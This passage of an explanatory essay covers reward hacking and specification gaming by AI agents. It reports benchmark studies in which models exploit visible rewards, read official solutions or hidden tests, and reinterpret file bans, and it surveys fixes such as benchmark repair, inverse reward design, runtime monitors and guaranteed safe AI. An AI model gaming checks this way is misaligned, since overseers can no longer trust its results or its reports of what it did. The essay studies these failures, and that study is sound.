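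GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow, and its hidden score was 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4. But the prompts had not stated the goal, which makes it hard to accuse a model of defeating it. Çağatan and Zhao therefore told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored without being told. Stating the requirement solved part of the problem in this one test, and the rest may have been a lack of ability.

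Training gives clearer evidence, because Çağatan and Zhao could compare the same small models before and after. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores. After training on the visible reward, the two largest earned about 22 points in the boat race by moving back and forth, while their hidden score ended near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned only 24 visible points for its laps, so the trained models had almost no reward incentive to prefer laps, and they had found the easier behaviour first. In another world, a prompt that encouraged the models to explore delayed the unwanted solution but did not prevent it. In a world where the reward matched the designers' aim, training improved the models' behaviour as intended.

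A good hidden score could also mislead. In a world that tests whether an agent will let people switch it off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the square that interrupts it for an object to collect and walked into it. An agent that understood the square might have behaved differently.

### Why benchmarks rank models differently

Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks of reward hacking and got almost opposite results.

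| Benchmark | What counts as gaming | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Accessing planted solutions or tests | 12 to 25% after a vague warning |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 78 to 100% |
| EvilGenie | Cheating on programming problems where the agent can tamper with the tests | At most 2% |

The first row covers the same four models, without Gemini. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

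Differences in opportunity explain much of this. On ImpossibleBench an agent cannot pass honestly, because the tests contradict the instructions. It must either fail or write code to suit the tests, and programmers often treat tests as the authority on what a program should do. An agent that can pass honestly may ignore a shortcut it does not need, or take one because it is quicker. A model that follows tests too literally could therefore do badly on ImpossibleBench without being inclined to search through other people's files.

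What researchers tell the agent also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model that both Roth and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues tested. It had by far the highest rates of five models on the planted files once there was any warning, but ranked fourth of seven on the shortcuts in the data. Prasad and colleagues' agents knew they were competing for a score, whereas Roth and colleagues' agents had an ordinary task to finish.

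A model's ability can raise or lower these measurements. A weak model gets a large gap on SpecBench because it cannot make the features work together, while a model that does very little on BAITBENCH looks honest. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate on BAITBENCH, 20.8 per cent, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the runs where it recorded at least one, its rate was 46.8 per cent, close to GPT-5.4's 50 per cent.

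## Methods for working with incomplete specifications and how they have fared

Engineers have no way to tell when a specification is complete, so they cannot wait until it is. They can repair a specification each time it fails, or build a machine that treats it as evidence of what people want. They can also leave the vague words for the machine to interpret, specify only what they can check, or try to prove a limit on harm.

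### Repairing a specification after each failure

Uber and Cruise each rewrote a rule after it had contributed to a death or a severe injury. Mistakes in a benchmark for AI agents do far less harm, so its maintainers can safely test whether a repair holds. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had received full credit on one of five benchmarks, looking for passes the agent had not earned. They counted such a pass as a violation only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had chosen to do so, and that this had affected its grade or was meant to.

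Most violations involved finding the official solution. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix bugs in real software projects, and a project's stored history sometimes contains the fix its programmers later made. The table counts a task as a violation if any of the model's passing attempts at it was a violation.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
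| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Luo and colleagues do not attribute the recent fall to better training, because they did not control for the agents' access to project histories and the internet. Fable 5.1 also failed 13 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, 12 of them with a violation. But this explains only a little of the fall, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 67 per cent on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

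The earlier rise shows why repairing only known failures is not enough. Luo and colleagues compared Opus 4.7 with the newer Fable 5 and found 25 tasks on which only Fable 5 had committed a violation, and one on which only Opus 4.7 had. If the maintainers had repaired just the tasks that Opus 4.7 exploited, many others would still have been open to Fable 5. They would have done better to check every task for the same fault.

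Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and then let agents attempt them again. In the first task, an agent had copied the official solution from the project's history. The solution's reference number also appeared in a settings field, but the program that ran the benchmark ignored that field, so deleting it would have had no effect. After the researchers removed the solution from the history, agents solved the task honestly in new attempts.

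In the second task, agents had to describe the joints and links of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded an existing description, each from a different place, so the researchers cut off the network rather than block a single address. Of nine new attempts, three by each model, only one passed. In that attempt, Fable 5 tried to install an ordinary software library, couldn't, and wrote its own replacement. Cutting off the network had therefore also blocked something that an honest agent might reasonably do.

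For the third repair, the researchers first blocked the command an agent had used to read protected material, and confirmed by rerunning it that it no longer worked. But another copy of a hidden test remained on the computer, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed that copy, no agent reached the protected material in another round of attempts, and one solved the task honestly.

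A round of attempts that finds no leak is weak evidence that none remains. If agents find a leak in one attempt out of seven, eight attempts will miss it 29 per cent of the time, and it takes 20 attempts to reduce that chance below 5 per cent. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that their repairs held against the agents they tried, within the number of attempts they allowed.

Maintainers can also look for gaps before ordinary users find them. Luo and colleagues describe a method in which one program attacks a task, another repairs it, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. On one benchmark, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 62 per cent to zero. Repeated repairs can therefore stop a particular attacker, but a stronger model may find gaps that the attacker missed.

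### Treating a written objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to make a robot cautious before its first failure. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works in those. The robot should therefore treat the reward as good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere.

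Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to keep to the paths in a park. Her test map has only paths and grass, and she assigns a reward of −1 to each square of path and −3 to each square of grass. The robot behaves well. In winter it comes to a frozen pond, which she never considered, and her reward assigns no value to ice. A robot that takes the reward literally incurs no penalty for crossing ice, so it drives across the pond.

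With inverse reward design, the robot considers many possible versions of what the designer really wants. It asks how likely she would have been to write this reward if a given version were true:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is how good the resulting behaviour on the test map would be according to the true reward, and β measures how reliably the designer picks rewards that work there. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each version of the true reward is. If the designer liked robots on the grass, the reward she picked would have produced bad behaviour on the test map, so that version is unlikely. But the map contained no ice, so the reward she picked would have worked equally well there whether she likes or dislikes ice.

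Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a square of ice being worth −20, 0 or +20. It can cross three squares of ice or go around them on six squares of path.

| True value of a square of ice | Total across the ice | Total by the path |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −60 | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| +20 | +60 | −6 |

The ice averages 0 and the path −6, so a robot that maximises the average still drives onto the pond despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added caution about bad outcomes. A robot that compares the worst cases takes the path, because −6 is better than −60. In their experiments the unforeseen terrain was lava, and the cautious robot avoided it far more reliably than the literal one.

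In 2018 Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan tested a related idea with people. Participants designed a separate reward for each environment, and a program used them all as evidence about one underlying reward. Designing rewards this way was faster and gave better results than writing a single reward for every environment at once, both in grid worlds and in planning a robot arm's movements, though these environments were much simpler than a city street.

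The method works in the park because the path offers a familiar alternative. A driverless car facing an unfamiliar emergency may have none. If its designers tested a penalty for hard braking only on clear roads, the car should treat the penalty as uncertain when a child runs out, but it still has to choose an action. If it treats everything new as potentially terrible, it may refuse to drive past a street decorated for a festival. The robot must also be able to detect that something is new, which it cannot do with ice if its camera cannot distinguish ice from pale paving.

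*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that most sources of data about people's goals fit several reward functions equally well, even with unlimited data, and that inferences from them depend heavily on assumptions about how people behave. The same problems affect cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. This gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction, but it still needs an accurate model of how the person's answers relate to what she wants.

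### Keeping the vague words

Companies that train language models have largely returned to writing specifications in ordinary English. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, both long descriptions of how a model should behave. OpenAI's document ranks instructions partly by who gives them, so that a user cannot override certain rules set by the company. Anthropic's relies more on explaining its reasons and on the model's judgement, though it also lists a few absolute prohibitions.

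A developer can train a model on such a document by having a language model grade replies against it and rewarding those with better grades. The trained model has to apply what it has learned to situations that the document never mentions. This ability is useful for interpreting words such as "erratic". A model that has learned why people dislike sudden swerves may recognise that swerving is justified to avoid a child but not a plastic bag, even if nobody has listed either case. But the developer cannot be sure in advance how the model will interpret the words. GLM-5.2, for example, took a ban on reading certain files to permit running them.

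Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 by looking for situations where the principles conflict. They used language models to write many requests that set one legitimate value against another, such as business success against fairness to poorer customers. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' responses differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

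Each company may want something different, so differences between companies are not necessarily faults. More tellingly, strong disagreement between models predicted problems in the documents themselves, including contradictory principles and passages open to several readings. Even the language models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges sometimes disagreed about whether a reply complied. When two readings are both reasonable, better training cannot establish which one the company meant, so someone at the company has to choose.

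The test gives developers an easy way to find passages that need such a choice. It will miss a passage that every model misreads in the same way, and because its requests are designed to create conflict, it does not measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Settling one conflict may create another. If a company states that fairness always takes priority over profit, a model might refuse to help a shop offer a discount to its regular customers.

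Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) objects more generally that it is unclear how a constitution affects what a model tends to do. Anyone can read the document, but the effective specification also depends on the graders and the training. For example, the GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, though OpenAI had not decided that it wanted flattery.

### Checking narrow properties while the system runs

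Engineers in aviation and railways usually specify a few properties exactly and build a simple device to enforce them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend the same for systems that contain AI. The most critical conventional systems have to fail less than once in a billion uses. Testing alone cannot establish this, since it would take about three billion uses without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. Engineers also have to understand how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components at present. They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that can detect errors and respond before they cause harm.

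In the standard design, called Simplex, a learned controller drives the car most of the time, and a simpler, verified backup takes over when a monitor detects danger. Ammann describes a version that only requires verifying that the car will stay, for a short time ahead, in a state from which the backup could rescue it, rather than proving that the learned controller will always keep the car safe.

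Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, the backup can brake at 8 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. The backup needs 25 metres to stop, and the car covers another 10 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore lets the learned controller hold its speed only while the obstacle is at least 35 metres away. This prevents the collision even if the learned controller never brakes, and it doesn't require a definition of good driving.

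The monitor needs an accurate figure for the car's braking deceleration. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor is still set for 8 m/s² and hands over at 30 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. The monitor should have handed over before the distance fell below 60 metres, so it also has to track the road surface.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such assumptions into a contract for each component. A contract for a pedestrian detector might state the lighting and distance at which it should work, how uncertain its answers may be and how quickly it must give them. If those conditions aren't met, the detector should report "unknown" instead of its best guess. Language models could help draft these contracts, but other tools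 and people would have to check them.

Reporting "unknown" is useful only if the rest of the system responds sensibly. The Uber car in Tempe classified Elaine Herzberg as an unknown object several times, and each time its software predicted that she would stay where she was. A contract between the detector and the prediction software could have required more caution about unknown objects near the road, but only if someone had thought to include that requirement.

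Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda and don't report trial results, so some of the most useful evidence on this approach comes from accidents. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off usually prevented the Tempe crash, which supports using an independent guard. But a fallback can also do harm, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

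Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a car can seldom avoid using AI, since it has to recognise other vehicles and people. A guard that uses the same cameras and similar software as the controller may make the same mistake. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and software, and restricting each component to conditions in which it works well. They also point out that a guard needs well-defined safety requirements to recognise an error. A guard that checks only whether the car can still stop will not prevent the car from weaving within its lane.

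Individual contracts can also miss failures that arise between components. Bloomfield and Rushby write that many of the worst recent accidents involved unexpected interactions between parts that were each working as required, much as Uber's braking rules interacted in Tempe.

### Proving a limit on harm

The most ambitious proposal, which Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, would extend proof from the machine to its effects on the world. The group, which includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing cannot establish that a powerful system is safe, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

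A guaranteed safe system needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each action the AI might take. A safety specification, ideally written after public deliberation, states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's proposed action meets the specification according to the world model. It might prove that some event never happens, or put an upper limit on the event's probability.

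In the driverless car example, the specification is a ranked set of rules, some written in temporal logic and others expressed as scores. The world model covers the car, the weather, the road and other people's behaviour. While the car drives, monitors check that the model's assumptions still hold, and if any fail, the car switches to a backup system with a smaller set of essential rules. Besides this runtime monitoring, the proposal includes a calculation of what the whole system will do.

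Any guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this in a simple case. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car's model takes ten steps a second and has a one in a million chance of error at each. An hour's drive has 36,000 steps, so a perfect proof that the car never hits anyone would justify about 96.5 per cent confidence for that hour. Somebody also has to estimate the chance of error at each step, because it can't be proved within the model.

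Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate and warn that Goodhart's law applies to any proxy for it. They rank specifications from none to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Between these extremes, engineers could write exact rules for a few properties, or write the rules in logic and use neural networks to recognise things such as "a pedestrian". They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions give different results.

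#### What the critics object to

The critics' main objection is that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. Ammann quotes a critique by Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs can apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of reality. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the present state of the world accurately enough, and he does not expect machines that make DNA to come with a proof that their products are harmless.

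Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that searches for inputs that make software break its rules. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that guaranteed safe AI has not solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather study particular threats directly. He also says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

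#### The replies

Some of the dispute comes from different ideas of what the proposal promises. Dickson says its advocates want proofs of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow a certain probability of harm, and that the aim is to quantify the risk.

Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a world model can be right without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Engineers can treat human behaviour the same way, by listing everything people might do and proving the system is safe in every case. She also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

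But a model that allows for everything can make the machine useless. Suppose a car has to allow for any pedestrian stepping off the pavement at 3 m/s, and people are standing two metres from its path. One of them could be in front of it in two-thirds of a second. If the car can brake immediately at 8 m/s², it is guaranteed to stop in that time only if it is travelling at 19 km/h or less. It would have to drive that slowly along every busy street, and even this model is not cautious enough, because some people run faster than 3 m/s. To allow 50 km/h, engineers would have to assume that people usually stay on the pavement, and the proof would then depend on that assumption. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the claim that such cautious models can still give useful guarantees, and says he wants to see a demonstration.

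The argument about DNA shows how changing a specification can make a proof possible. According to Steve Omohundro, another co-author, a board of experts would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. He says that he and Max Tegmark never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. Proving that a machine keeps to a list is much more practical. But the board must still decide the vague question of which sequences are harmful. It may approve a dangerous one by mistake, and the machine could not make any harmless sequence that the board had not yet considered.

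Ammann suggests a rule closer to biology. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. This avoids simulating a whole body, which Dickson's critique treated as necessary. She concedes that the check would forbid some useful gene therapies. The check would also leave a gap if "harmful" covers more than viral infection, since a sequence that lets bacteria produce a poison might not help anything enter a cell.

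The two sides disagree less about the programme's scope than about its value. Ammann thinks the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She favours fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates limit the method to such closed fields when discussing its feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing for its importance. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect a great deal, and that a verified gatekeeper could contain a general system that is itself unverified. The complaint still applies to work that people want from general systems but cannot specify, including ordinary conversation.

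Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against $1,000 on a much simpler physical case, a mechanical lock that cannot be picked. He wins if nobody has formally verified a design for one and made at least three copies by the end of 2026. If someone does, experts will have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. As the two sides settled the terms, an onlooker remarked that defining "pick a lock" would be much of the difficulty.

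#### The British programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million of funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was to have been the largest test of the idea. Dalrymple was its first director. In the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. One part of the programme would build a language for world models, specifications and proofs, and another would develop a general method for using AI within them.

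ARIA has since cancelled the second part. In an interview published by ARIA (2025) that November, the programme's leaders described widening the first part from controlling physical systems to a general set of tools for mathematical assurance, including verifying software and hardware. Ammann has taken over as director and Dalrymple has become an adviser. ARIA says it changed course because advanced AI was progressing so quickly, and that it will now apply the tools to cybersecurity.

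The change moves the programme towards software, where specifications are easier to write and formal methods have their best record. ARIA stopped before anyone had tried the general method, so the change does not show that the original plan was impossible. In the applied work ARIA now plans, some teams will build and verify security-critical components and others will attack them, which could expose requirements that the first teams forgot to specify.
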